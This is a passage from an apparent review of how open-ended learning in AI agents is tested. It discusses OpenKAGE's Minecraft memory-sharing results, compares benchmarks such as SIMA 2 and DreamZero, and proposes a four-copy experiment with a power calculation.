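Individual learning explains most of the gain in survival. Deaths fell by 10.5 per agent when agents could use their own memories and skills, and by only another 1.2 when they could also share them. Sharing may help more with hard goals, but the difference is small, at six agents with sharing against two without, and the six came from only four of the ten runs. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that ten runs are too few to show which components matter. All versions did better than their re-implementation of Voyager, in which 29 of 30 agents never got past iron tools.

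Between 62% and 65% of the agents' calls to stored programs ran programs written by other agents. By day 30, an agent using the default language model could call about 132 programs, about 44 of which it had written itself. If it chose programs without regard to who wrote them, about 67% of its calls would go to other agents' programs. The agents therefore reused other agents' programs almost as readily as their own, though this does not show how much those programs helped.

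Yuan and colleagues then gave one group's accumulated knowledge to a new group that used a weaker language model, while a control group with the same weaker model started with none. Over three runs each, agents given the knowledge died an average of 19.7 times, compared with 25.7 in the control group, and seven of nine found diamonds, compared with three of nine. This is useful evidence because only the stored knowledge differed between the groups. But all runs used the same generated world, and the new group played the same game as the old one, so the result shows transfer to a new group of agents but not to a new task.

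### What the tests have in common

The tests differ a good deal in what they change and what the designers settled in advance:

| Test | What was new | What the designers settled in advance | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoni and Baldassarre | Goal | Form of the movements | Skill babbling |
| REAL-X | Goal | Table, objects and scoring rule | Random actions |
| SIMA 2 | Instance, goal and some rules | Screen, keyboard and mouse | Its predecessor |
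| ARC-AGI-3 | Goal and rules | Turn-based format | People |
| DreamZero, ten new tasks | Goal, in new rooms | The robot and its recordings | Models trained on other robots |
| DreamZero, second robot | State and action spaces | The play data | None |
| OpenKAGE, new group | The learner only | World and controls | Same model with empty memory |

None of these designs rules out explanations other than open-ended learning. One is that the agent may have met the test tasks in pretraining. Overlap in the robot data would have helped DreamZero's rivals, but web video almost certainly contains ironing and shoelaces, which helped DreamZero. Searching billions of video frames for a particular movement is harder than inventing tasks after training ends, with objects and rules that no website describes.

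Drawing held-out tasks from the training generator causes a similar problem. Suppose a generator combines 20 actions with 50 objects to give 1,000 tasks, and researchers hold out 100 at random. The agent still practises each action in about 45 training tasks and meets each object in about 18, so only the pairings are new. If the researchers instead hold out every task that uses either of two chosen actions, they could also report "100 held-out tasks", but the agent would never have practised those two actions.

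A language model's prior knowledge is harder to remove. An agent that plays Minecraft well may be drawing on guides in its training data. In the OpenKAGE transfer experiment, both groups used the same model, so that model's prior knowledge can't explain why the group given advice did better. But a stronger model wrote the advice, and some of it may have come from that model's training data rather than from its agents' experience.

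### A comparison that would separate the explanations

Researchers could separate these explanations with four copies of the same pretrained robot:

- One copy goes straight to the test.
- One receives a library of advice and programs that a copy of its model wrote without ever acting, as long as the library an experienced robot would build.
- One practises for a year on tasks that people chose in advance, and keeps what it learns.
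- One practises for a year on tasks it chooses itself, and keeps what it learns.

After the year ends, people who took no part in building the robots would write the test tasks, with a separate set for each of the four kinds of change. Suppose the results for new goals were:

| Copy | Success on new goals |
|---|---|
| Straight to the test | 40% |
| Library written without experience | 45% |
| Practice on tasks people chose | 55% |
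| Practice on tasks it chose | 63% |

Pretraining would account for the 40%, and writing down what the model already knew would add 5 points. Practice on set tasks would add another 10. Only the last 8 points would come from letting the robot choose what to learn, which is the contribution claimed for open-ended learning.

An 8-point difference takes many trials to detect. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference between 55% and 63% is about √(0.48/n), where n is the number of test tasks for each copy, so n has to be about 300 for 8 points to be twice the standard error. REAL used 50 goals, and DreamZero's main test of new tasks used ten tasks with eight attempts each.

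First attempts are also a poor measure for the largest changes, since all four copies would probably fail at first with a newly fitted arm. The researchers should therefore let every copy keep practising during the test and record how many attempts each needs to succeed reliably.
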